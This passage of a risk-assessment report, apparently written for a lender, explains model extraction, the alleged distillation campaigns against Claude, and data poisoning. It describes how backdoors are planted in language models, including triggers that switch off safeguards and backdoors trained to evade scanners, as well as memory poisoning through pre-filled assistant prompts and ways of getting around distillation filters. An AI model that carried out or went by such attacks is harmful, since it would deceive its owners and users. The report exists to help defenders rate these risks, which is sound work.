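The number h, called the width, is much smaller than l. In the largest LLaMA model the researchers tested, h is 8,192 and l is 32,000. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of only h patterns. If h were 2, the list for a third prompt would be a mixture of the lists for the first two. To find the width, an attacker sends more than h prompts and counts how many of the lists are independent of one another. A standard decomposition of the same lists gives W, apart from a transformation that the attacker can't determine.

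Commercial services didn't return full lists of scores. They gave probabilities for the few most likely tokens, but also let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. By raising five tokens by the same large amount, an attacker could push them all into the top five and read off their relative scores. One of the five has to serve as a fixed reference, so each query reveals four new scores. For a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 50,000, recovering W takes about

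(50,000 ÷ 4) × 2,048 ≈ 26 million queries

The width alone needs scores for only slightly more than 2,048 tokens per prompt, or about a million queries in total. These queries are short and cost very little:

| OpenAI model | What the researchers recovered | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ada and Babbage | The whole last layer, including the widths (1,024 and 2,048) | Under $20 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | The width | Under $200 |
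| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Nothing more, but they estimated the price of the last layer | Under $2,000 |

Carlini and colleagues got OpenAI's approval before extracting the parameters and deleted them afterwards. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers also describe a version that needs only control over token scores, so hiding the probabilities would not have been enough.

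The attack is now mainly of historical interest. Outsiders could use it to learn a model's width, which OpenAI kept secret and which often indicates total size, but it fell far short of producing a working copy. In the largest LLaMA model, the last layer has about 262 million (32,000 × 8,192) of the 65 billion parameters, or 0.4 per cent.

Later theory has concentrated on simpler models. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies hidden Markov models, an early kind of language model, and a broader class with a similar structure. It also lists what other researchers had extracted from large language models, such as prompts and the method a model uses to choose its next word. In its rating, the lender can treat recovering all of a large model's parameters through queries as very unlikely and concentrate on distillation.

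### The Claude campaigns

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops Claude, accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using Claude's outputs to train their own models. The company doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

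| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it allegedly wanted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, and politically acceptable replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning, coding, use of software tools, and computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of software tools |

DeepSeek allegedly used Claude in different ways. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that could have led to a finished answer, which gives a copier the method as well as the result. Others had Claude grade answers during another model's training. Grading transfers Claude's judgement without copying its replies, so the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how much ability was extracted.

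According to Anthropic, the laboratories bought access from proxy services that resell it through large networks of accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, the network opened another.

Anthropic detected the campaigns by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts had identical traffic patterns, coordinated timing and shared payment methods. To identify the laboratories, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies that saw the same activity. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half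 its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Fox News reported in *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* that none of the three labs had yet replied to its questions. Anthropic expressed "high confidence" in its attributions, but outsiders can't check most of the evidence.

TweakTown reported that Anthropic also accused operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. In September, Anthropic reported a much larger total for Alibaba and attributed campaigns to seven laboratories. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) lists Anthropic's other September figures: more than 23 million exchanges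 for Moonshot from May to July, 12.1 million for DeepSeek in 14 days, 3.4 million for Zhipu (also called Z.ai) in 17 days, and 400,000 for Xiaomi in 20 days. Because the periods differ, the totals can't be used to rank the laboratories by effort.

### Why a limit on each account may fail

Dividing February's exchanges by the number of accounts gives

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 exchanges per account

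A software developer could send that many in a few weeks of ordinary work. A limit of 1,000 exchanges per account would not have affected the average account, although it might have caught some of the busier ones. Anthropic counted only "hundreds" of accounts for Moonshot. If there were fewer than a thousand, they averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each.

The two Alibaba disclosures give very different averages:

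| Disclosure | Period | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 22 April to 5 June | 28.8 million | About 25,000 | 1,150 | 26 |
| September | May to July | 151 million | Over 3,500 | 43,000 | 470 |

The periods overlap, so adding the two totals could count some exchanges twice. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that the September accounts all used one fixed prompt to extract Claude's reasoning. This let Anthropic link the accounts. The June total may include accounts that didn't use that prompt, which would help explain why it has more accounts but fewer exchanges.

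A limit can still make copying harder. If each account had been limited to 100 exchanges, February's campaigns would have needed 160,000 accounts instead of 24,000. Anthropic can't set the limit that low without losing real customers, but the lender can, because few people apply for a loan more than a few times a year. If the lender allows each verified customer 20 queries a year, an attacker who needs 100,000 queries within a year must use 5,000 identities. The 21-query attack needs only two, so a lender with a simple model should also withhold the probabilities or round them heavily.

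### Ordinary practice, breach of terms or theft

OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the charge on 12 February 2026 in a letter to the US House committee on competition with China. In the letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies got around its access restrictions through outside routing services and unauthorised resellers. Google made a similar complaint that month, according to Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*.

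On 8 September the NSA, CISA and FBI publicly sided with the US companies. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), they allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have taken billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy.

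China's Commerce Ministry rejected the allegations as groundless the next day. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused the United States of a double standard.

The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary, and Anthropic calls it "a widely used and legitimate training method". The charge of hypocrisy also has some force. Computer Weekly points out that many people accuse the same US developers of training on other people's work without permission. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its own.

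But the accusation also concerns false accounts and evasion of regional restrictions, which a general defence of distillation doesn't cover. If Anthropic's evidence is sound, the laboratories broke its terms of service and deceived it to get access. Calling this "theft" is harder to justify, since Anthropic kept its model and sold at least some of the access. A court could find that a customer broke a contract without treating the outputs as stolen property.

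Describing distillation as normal practice rather than a crime shouldn't change the harm figure in a rating, because a lost sale costs the owner the same either way. It may change the likelihood, because companies that regard distillation as normal will try it more readily. The threat of a breach-of-contract suit also does little to deter a copier beyond the reach of the owner's courts.

US law had changed little by the end of 2026. In mid-October, Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the government had not responded to distillation by putting any company on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named foreign organisations. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act was still before Congress a month later, when Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, urged lawmakers to pass it.

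On 20 November the chairmen of two House committees published the results of a seven-month investigation. They recommended imposing costs on illicit extraction and, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, banning Chinese models from federal systems. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three bills to the annual defence legislation. All three concern chips or chipmaking machines. They could slow distillation indirectly, because anyone copying a model still needs chips to train on the outputs they collect.

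### How good the copy is

None of these disclosures measures how much the copiers gained. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" and "substantial", but the company couldn't quantify them precisely. Tom's Hardware describes DeepSeek's 2025 model and Kimi K3 as not quite as capable as the best American models, which is a journalist's judgement of the finished products.

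Comparing Kimi with Claude wouldn't show how much Kimi gained from Claude's outputs. Moonshot has its own researchers, data and computers, so Kimi's performance reflects much more than what it may have learned from Claude. A proper test would be to train the same model twice, once with the harvested outputs and once without, and compare the results. The accused companies are best placed to run this test, but they have little reason to publish the results.

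Liu and colleagues measured how good the copied models were, but only for small image classifiers. Agreement between the copies and the originals varied too much between datasets for the results to apply to a language model or a loan model.

The lender can measure the risk to its own model by having a colleague train a copy using an ordinary customer account and a fixed number of queries, then testing the copy on past applications. It should record how accurately the copy predicts real outcomes separately from how often it agrees with the original. If the copy is no better than a model the colleague could build from public data, a competitor has little to gain from extracting the model.

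An established competitor may not want a copy of the lender's model, because it already has its own records of who defaulted. Those records are better training data than another company's predictions of who will default. A new lender with no loan history has more reason to copy the model, and so does a fraudster who wants to know where the line between approval and refusal falls.

### Putting a value on the loss

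Microsoft's scheme rates the copying of secret weights Critical but gives no figure for what the copy is worth, so a team that wants to calculate an expected loss has to find one. The full development budget is an obvious choice but a poor measure of the harm, because the owner still has the model and doesn't have to build it again.

The estimate of likelihood should include replacement cost, because the more a copier could save, the harder it might try. If each of the 151 million exchanges in Alibaba's alleged campaign produced 1,000 tokens, the bill would be about $7.6 million at the $50 per million output tokens that Exame gives for Claude Fable. The length of the replies is a guess, and the real bill was probably lower, because most of the misuse Anthropic reported involved other Claude models and the NSA, CISA and FBI describe copiers sharing subscriptions bought in bulk. Copying makes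 financial sense if the bill plus the cost of training is well below the cost of developing the same abilities independently.

The owner mainly loses exclusivity. A competitor with a copy takes customers or forces prices down until the owner replaces the model or competitors would have caught up anyway. A single copy therefore does less harm to an owner who replaces the model every six months than to one who keeps it in use for five years. MiniMax's alleged switch to Anthropic's newest model within a day suggests that copiers also put a high value on new models.

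Extraction causes a second loss when the copied model helps attackers carry out later attacks, such as evasion. The team should count only the increase in expected fraud that the copy causes. If it ranks evasion separately, it should leave that increase out of the harm for evasion.

In an invented example, the lender's model earns it $500,000 a year more than an off-the-shelf one would. A rival with a copy would take a fifth of that advantage for 18 months. The copy would also raise the chance of a $400,000 fraud from 5 to 15 per cent.

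| Loss | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exclusivity | $500,000 × 0.20 × 1.5 | $150,000 |
| Extra fraud | $400,000 × (0.15 − 0.05) | $40,000 |
| Investigation and legal costs | Estimate | $30,000 |
| Copies without safeguards | None for a loan model | $0 |
| Total | | $220,000 |

If the model cost $1 million to develop, adding that to the total would overstate the harm more than fivefold. The largest entry applies only if somebody uses the copy to compete, so a lone fraudster would cause only $70,000 of harm.

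For the developer of a powerful general model, the largest losses may belong in the row with a zero. Anthropic argues that distilled models are unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks. The public bears the losses from such misuse, so a company that counts only its own losses will leave them out.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China (2026) gives a reason to take the argument seriously. The committees report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had held back from general release five months earlier. Zhipu publishes the model's weights, and the committees estimate that removing its safeguards costs a few thousand dollars. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to distil Claude while developing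 GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

None of this shows how much of the model's ability came from Claude. Anyone can strip the safeguards from a published model, whether or not its developer copied another model. The harm rating for distillation should therefore count only the harm that distillation added. If Zhipu would have taken six months longer to reach the same level without distillation, the added harm is what attackers could do with the model in those six months. If Zhipu would have reached that level just as soon, the added harm is zero, even though the model is dangerous.

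Distillation can also expose private information. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent their customers' live conversations to Claude and used the replies as training data. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that some of these conversations contained sensitive information. According to Exame, Moonshot's customers thought they were talking to an ordinary Kimi model. A team that rates model extraction only as a loss to the model's owner would miss the harm to those customers.

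### Whether the owner would notice

Unlike membership inference, copying a large language model takes so many queries that the owner has a real chance of noticing. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for new accounts that immediately run at their maximum usage, individual subscriptions with as much traffic as a whole company, and coordinated activity across several providers.

In October, Anthropic claimed in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new defences had reduced the data that distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 per cent. Zhou explains that one of these defences stops users from editing a conversation's history, a method copiers had used to get at Claude's reasoning. Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of a campaign starting, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de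 ses copieurs*.

Those results come from Anthropic's own tests, and Clubic notes that the company doesn't know how long the defences will last. Anthropic can measure a reduction only among the copiers it knows about. Tom's Hardware reports that copiers can also avoid the company's systems by buying logs of conversations that other people had through legitimate accounts.

Anthropic says that its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1 per cent of legitimate requests. Press accounts of the defences give no matching figure for the copiers that get through. Even the false-alarm rate means little without knowing how common copying is. Suppose the filters catch every copier's request and wrongly block exactly 0.1 per cent of the rest. Out of a million requests:

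| Share of requests from copiers | Copiers' requests blocked | Legitimate requests blocked | Share of blocked requests that are legitimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |

A company under heavy attack can therefore use such a filter with little harm to its customers, but if copiers seldom target a company, most of the people it blocks will be innocent. The agencies suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers so that the data are less useful. If the suspect is a paying customer, however, that customer gets worse answers without warning, whereas a blocked customer would know to complain.

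Defending the model also costs money. Anthropic says it gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, according to Clubic. Since 24 September it has charged for some of the requests it blocks, including legitimate ones, to make repeated attempts more expensive.

Watermarks and fingerprints help owners recognise copies of their models. To watermark a language model, the owner slightly shifts its choice of words in a secret pattern, which a model trained on its outputs may pick up. A fingerprint is a set of unusual inputs for which the owner knows the original model's answers. If a suspect model gives the same odd answers, it may be a copy.

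The error rate of a fingerprint depends on how often an independent model would match by chance. Suppose the lender keeps 20 applications that its model gets wrong, and accuses a rival whose model makes at least 15 of the same mistakes. If an independent model would make each mistake 30 per cent of the time, the lender would wrongly accuse about one independent model in 23,000. But lenders train their models on similar data, and the models tend to make similar mistakes. If the figure is 60 per cent, the lender would wrongly accuse about one in eight. These calculations also treat the 20 mistakes as unrelated, and chance matches would be more common if they were related. The lender needs to test the fingerprint on models known to be independent before it accuses anyone.

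By the time an owner correctly accuses someone of copying its model, the copy already exists. The owner can close accounts, sue, or release a better model, but it can't recall the copy. The House Homeland Security Committee describes how users can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. Yeni Şafak reports that Anysphere, the US company behind the Cursor coding tool, built its main model on one of Moonshot's. If a base model contains abilities taken from Claude, those abilities can reach companies that never dealt with the copier, and replacing the model can take months of work.

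### Stolen weight files

A thief who breaks into a server and takes the weight file achieves all three goals. The copy is exact, works without further queries, and contains everything the owner's training put into the weights. It does not include any safeguards that run as separate filters.

The lender should list this theft separately in the risk register, because it needs different estimates and different defences. Encryption, restricted access and monitoring of outgoing data can stop an intruder from obtaining a usable copy of the file, but query limits, rounded probabilities and watermarks cannot. Monitoring might detect the transfer of a model with 65 billion parameters, which takes up 130 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. It is less likely to detect the transfer of a logistic regression with 21 parameters, which fits in the body of an email.

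The harm figures can use most of the same inputs, with the copy's quality set to 100 per cent. The likelihood should be based on the company's experience of ordinary break-ins and insider theft, since success rates in model extraction papers don't measure how well the company protects its servers.

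## Rating data poisoning

Microsoft gave data poisoning its top rating in 2023, while the experts who advised Bitton and colleagues put it near the bottom. A single rating is hard to agree on partly because poisoning covers several kinds of attack. An attacker can ruin a model for everybody, change its answer about one person, or plant a fault that does nothing until the attacker triggers it.

### Who gets hurt

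Suppose the lender's model decides 10,000 applications a year and gets 90 per cent of them right. A saboteur might change many of the "repaid" labels in the training data to "defaulted". If accuracy drops to 85 per cent, another 500 applicants a year get the wrong decision. The lender will probably notice the drop the next time it tests the model, unless its test records come from the same poisoned source.

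Other attackers want to change only a few chosen answers. A competitor might want the lender's model to refuse a loan to one particular business. If the attack works, the model's accuracy changes by a hundredth of a percentage point, which no routine test would detect, but the business may fail without the loan. An attacker can also target a subject, for example by planting false claims about vaccines in a language model's training text.

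A backdoor lets the attacker decide when the harm happens. A fraudster could train the lender's model to approve any application that names a certain made-up employer. The model handles other applications normally, so its accuracy on past applications doesn't change. The lender loses money each time the fraudster applies, and the fraudster can sell the trigger to others. In a language model, the harm depends on what the trigger does. A chatbot that answers in gibberish is a nuisance, but one that sends a customer's files to a stranger could do lasting damage.

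| Kind of poisoning | Who loses first | Visible in a routine accuracy test? | Harm in the lender's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degrades the whole model | Applicants in general | Usually | High each month, but usually short-lived |
| Aimed at chosen inputs | The people or subjects the attacker picked | Rarely | Small in total, severe for each victim |
| Backdoor | Depends on what the trigger does; here, the lender | No | Moderate each month, possibly for years |

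### Whether more data dilutes the poison

Papers on poisoning usually give the amount of poisoned data as a share of the training data. If an attack's success depends on that share, large models are fairly safe, because an attacker would need to supply a lot of text. One earlier study of language models assumed an attacker who controlled 0.1 per cent of the text. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would be about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

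Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether attackers need more poisoned documents when the training set is larger. They trained language models of four sizes from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random points. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. They ran every combination three times, which made 72 models.

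Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until it met the phrase, then produce gibberish. The researchers measured this by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 after the trigger as a success. With 100 documents the attack failed, but with 250 it worked at every size:

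| Parameters | Tokens of training text | 250 documents as a share of the text | Rise in perplexity after the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | About 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The last column gives approximate values from late in training, read from a chart Anthropic published. If the attack's success had depended on the poisoned share of the training data, an attacker who needed 250 documents for the smallest model would have needed about 5,400 for the largest.

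The researchers then tried other backdoors. They continued training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1 to 5 per cent, and again the attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data for the Llama model from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

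Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models make up for the dilution by learning from fewer examples. A simple loan model shows another likely reason. If the model gives each employer its own weight, adding honest records doesn't affect the weight for the fraudster's made-up employer, because those records never mention it. But an attacker who wants to change the weight on income has to counteract every honest record that includes an income.

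If the lender fine-tunes a chatbot on customers' emails, it should therefore limit how many emails any one sender can contribute. Adding more honest emails would do little to prevent a backdoor. An attacker could still get around the limit by using many accounts, as the companies accused of copying Claude allegedly did.

### What the 250 documents don't show

A backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger is one of the least harmful kinds, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says it's unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. Earlier researchers found it harder to make a model write unsafe code or ignore its safeguards than to make it produce gibberish. The fine-tuning experiments did get past safeguards, but the attack requires access to the fine-tuning data, which a stranger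 posting on the web doesn't have.

Developers also train a language model further before release, to make it helpful and teach it to refuse harmful requests. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites Souly and colleagues as showing that backdoors survive this stage, but Souly and colleagues state they didn't test this. They call the earlier evidence inconclusive. One study found that gibberish backdoors survived in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Another found that larger models were more likely to keep a backdoor, but those backdoors were planted after the first stage of training.

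Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the behaviour the attacker wants to implant. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to make a hidden call to a software tool. Across 161 runs, the backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up almost half of the data, and it became common only from about 1,000. Near this threshold, success depended on the run's random starting conditions. As in the earlier study, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data, but the attacker needed at least three times as many as in that study.

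Backdoors with more complicated triggers take even more examples to train. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested backdoors that respond only when several phrases appear in the same input. With nine phrases, some runs failed to learn the backdoor from 10,000 examples, and with ten phrases most failed. This helps defenders a little because it pushes attackers toward simpler triggers, which ordinary users are more likely to set off by accident.

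Model size may matter too. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model needed fewer poisoned examples than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, although the researchers ran the larger model only once at each of the higher poison counts. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that sensitivity to poison changes with model size and training progress. The "near-constant" finding therefore applies to the model sizes and backdoor that Souly and colleagues tested, and may not hold for every model.

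In a team's risk register, a range from a few hundred to several thousand documents would fit these results better than a single figure of 250 for every backdoor. Backdoors that produce complicated behaviour belong at the upper end. The results all come from language models, so the lender would need its own test for a loan classifier.

### Medical misinformation

In a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*, Alber and colleagues poisoned medical text without using a trigger. They worked with the Pile, a public collection of text for training language models, and had an AI system write 150,000 false medical articles in 24 hours. According to the passage quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001 per cent) with vaccine misinformation, which led to a 4.8 per cent increase in harmful content.

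Before using that figure, a team should check whether it is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If an unpoisoned model gave harmful answers to 10 per cent of questions, a relative increase of 4.8 per cent would raise the rate to about 10.5 per cent, while a rise of 4.8 percentage points would raise it to 14.8 per cent. Even the smaller increase could affect many people if the model answers millions of medical questions.

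NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, says the most popular open-source medical benchmarks couldn't detect the poisoned models. The researchers are developing a way to check a model's medical claims against a database of established facts, which would catch false answers whether or not poisoning caused them.

The share of poisoned text may matter more here than it does for a backdoor, because accurate articles about vaccines contradict the false ones, while ordinary text doesn't contradict an invented trigger. If the effect depends on the share, poisoning a model trained on 10 trillion tokens to the same degree would take 200,000 articles. The researchers wrote most of that number in a day, so getting the articles into the training data would be harder than writing them.

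### Getting data into public sources

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, showed that poisoning a training dataset could be cheap. Many large image datasets are only lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images again. Some addresses are on expired domains that anyone can buy. For $60, the researchers could have controlled 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images.

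The researchers simulated the attack on their own copy of the dataset and left the public one unpoisoned. Replacing 1,000 images, or 0.00025 per cent of the total, made the trained model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. Attempts to make a safety filter flag a harmless picture as obscene succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time. The researchers also bought a few of the lapsed domains and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

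Volunteers remove most vandalism from Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, and a snapshot can preserve an edit that lasted only an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5 per cent of English articles, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep a real attacker well below that.

After hearing from the researchers, the maintainers of six of the image datasets published hashes, short codes computed from a file's contents. A downloader can use them to reject any picture that has changed. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still came without hashes. Checking hashes also excludes pictures with harmless changes, because websites often resize or recompress images. In one dataset, 2.9 million of the 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their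 original hashes, so a strict check would have rejected 62 per cent of those still online.

Hashes don't help with ordinary web pages, which have no trusted original to compare against. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) notes that Wikipedia supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in one modern training set, while general web crawls supply most of the text. The paper traces planted text from web pages into the crawl, through the developer's data cleaning, and into the trained model's replies.

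An attacker can fail at any of those steps. If only 5 per cent of planted pages reach the training set, an attacker who needs 250 must publish about 5,000. Anthropic argues that getting poisoned text into the training data was always the attackers' main difficulty, so knowing the required number doesn't help them much. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the developer can inspect the data and the finished model after the attacker has acted, though this helps only developers who do inspect them.

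The lender's exposure depends on its data sources. Few of the systems in the 2023 survey gave outsiders direct access to training data, but many used public sources. If the lender trains its loan model only on its own repayment records, someone who posts poisoned data online can't affect that model. Its chatbot almost certainly starts from a language model trained on the web, so it may be affected by poisoned data that somebody posted years earlier.

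### Poisoned models from other people

Nearly half of the survey's respondents fine-tuned a model that somebody else had trained, and the provider of that model has far more power over its training data than a stranger who posts web pages. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that outsiders have to keep the amount of poison small to avoid alerting the developer, so most researchers test defences with 5 per cent or less of the training data poisoned. A dishonest developer can poison all of it, and a defence that works at 5 per cent may fail against the resulting model.

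Researchers often share trained models because training a large one takes a lot of computing. According to *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, clinical researchers use shared models for tasks such as summarising clinical notes.

One poisoned base model can affect thousands of companies, so the total harm can be very large even if the harm to each company is small. The lender should rate only the harm to itself and its customers. An attacker who poisons a public model is unlikely to have designed the backdoor around loan approvals, because a backdoor that switches off safeguards or leaks data would be useful against many more victims. The lender's chatbot is therefore at greater risk than its loan classifier.

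### Document stores and memories

Some language models look up documents before answering, a method called retrieval. If the lender's chatbot consults a folder of policy documents, anyone who can edit the folder can change its answers immediately. Assistants may also keep a memory of earlier conversations, and an attacker who plants text in that memory can affect later ones. Neither attack requires access to training or changes the model's weights.

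Kiribuchi and colleagues class the poisoning of retrieval stores as prompt injection, which means slipping instructions into the text a model reads. That fits this ranking's definition of data poisoning, which covers only training data. The lender should give these attacks their own line in the risk register, because they are much easier to attempt than poisoning training data and usually much easier to undo. Once somebody has found the false document, deleting it stops the harm.

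There is good evidence that people attempt memory poisoning. Microsoft (2026) reported many attempts to plant lasting recommendations in AI assistants. Businesses put links on their pages that opened an assistant with a pre-filled prompt, which included an instruction to remember the company favourably. According to Search Engine Journal, a trade news site, Microsoft counted more than 50 prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, hidden behind buttons that offered to summarise a page.

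Microsoft found that some of these attempts worked better than others. Each could affect only the person who clicked, and a biased product recommendation does little harm, though one about a medicine or an investment could do more. The use of this attack by ordinary companies for marketing makes it more likely, since a cheap attack with a commercial motive will attract many more people than one that appeals only to criminals.

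### How few cases anyone has confirmed

The best-known real cases of training-data poisoning are still Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the ransomware samples sent to VirusTotal. All three attacks had visible effects.

In 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset and looked for one. They searched two image datasets for domains where both the owner and the pictures had changed. In the smaller dataset, the only such domain belonged to someone who had bought it to show advertisements. They found none in the larger dataset, although they checked only a few thousand of its domains by hand. The 31 companies in Microsoft's report targeted memory rather than training.

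So confirmed cases are very few, and the lender can reasonably enter a low chance of an attempted backdoor, but not zero. The number of known cases depends on how many attacks people make and how many of those owners discover and disclose. If owners noticed and reported only one backdoor in 50, 20 attacks would produce, on average, fewer than one known case. All three famous cases had visible effects, as one would expect if owners mostly miss the quiet attacks.

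### What tests and scanners catch

An accuracy test reveals a backdoor only if one of the test inputs contains the trigger. The poisoned models that Souly and colleagues fine-tuned did about as well on standard benchmarks as unpoisoned ones. They also behaved normally when a prompt contained a phrase similar to the trigger, so an auditor who almost guessed the trigger would still have seen nothing wrong.

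Auditors who can only question a model are bad at finding some hidden behaviours, even when they know roughly what to look for. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), such audits caught 3.3 per cent or less, while checking the training data directly worked better.

Scanners examine the model itself, such as its weights or internal activity. If poisoned models are rare, most of a scanner's alarms may be false, as with the filters against copying.

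Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looked for backdoor triggers without running the model. The method ranks the tokens in the model's vocabulary by a statistic computed from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. But an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. In eight models trained to evade it, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but not overall.

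Other methods find roughly what the trigger is about. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was the word "deployment" in a special format. Its method ranked similar phrases highest, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, which dropped its safeguards when a request appeared between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet*, the method pointed to role-play as an old-fashioned character. Such clues would help an investigator who already suspected the model, but someone who only tried the phrases and got normal answers might wrongly clear it.

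An owner can also monitor the model while it runs. The detector in *SilentCall* checks an agent's calls to software tools. In a test on 10,007 cases, it caught every attack, with a false-positive rate of 1.73 per cent, and added about half a second to each call on average. An agent that makes 1,000 legitimate calls a day would set off about 17 false alarms. That number is manageable, but the detector is useful only if somebody reviews its alarms.

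The lender cannot take a detection rate for its own model from these results, because the tests used backdoors that researchers had built, mostly in small models, and a real attacker can try the published scanners before releasing anything. The lender should treat the published rate as an upper limit on its chance of detecting a backdoor.

### What it costs to remove

If the lender finds poisoned records in the data for a small loan classifier, it can delete them and retrain the model in minutes. Retraining a large language model costs far more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For the 13-billion-parameter models in the Souly study, that comes to about 14,000 hours on a chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second, or $42,000 at $3 an hour. A model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, would cost 100 times as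 much, about $4.2 million, excluding staff costs.

Retraining also works only if the owner has found the poisoned documents, because a new model trained on the same data would learn the same backdoor. An owner who knows that a trigger exists but can't identify the documents behind it may have to discard a whole data source.

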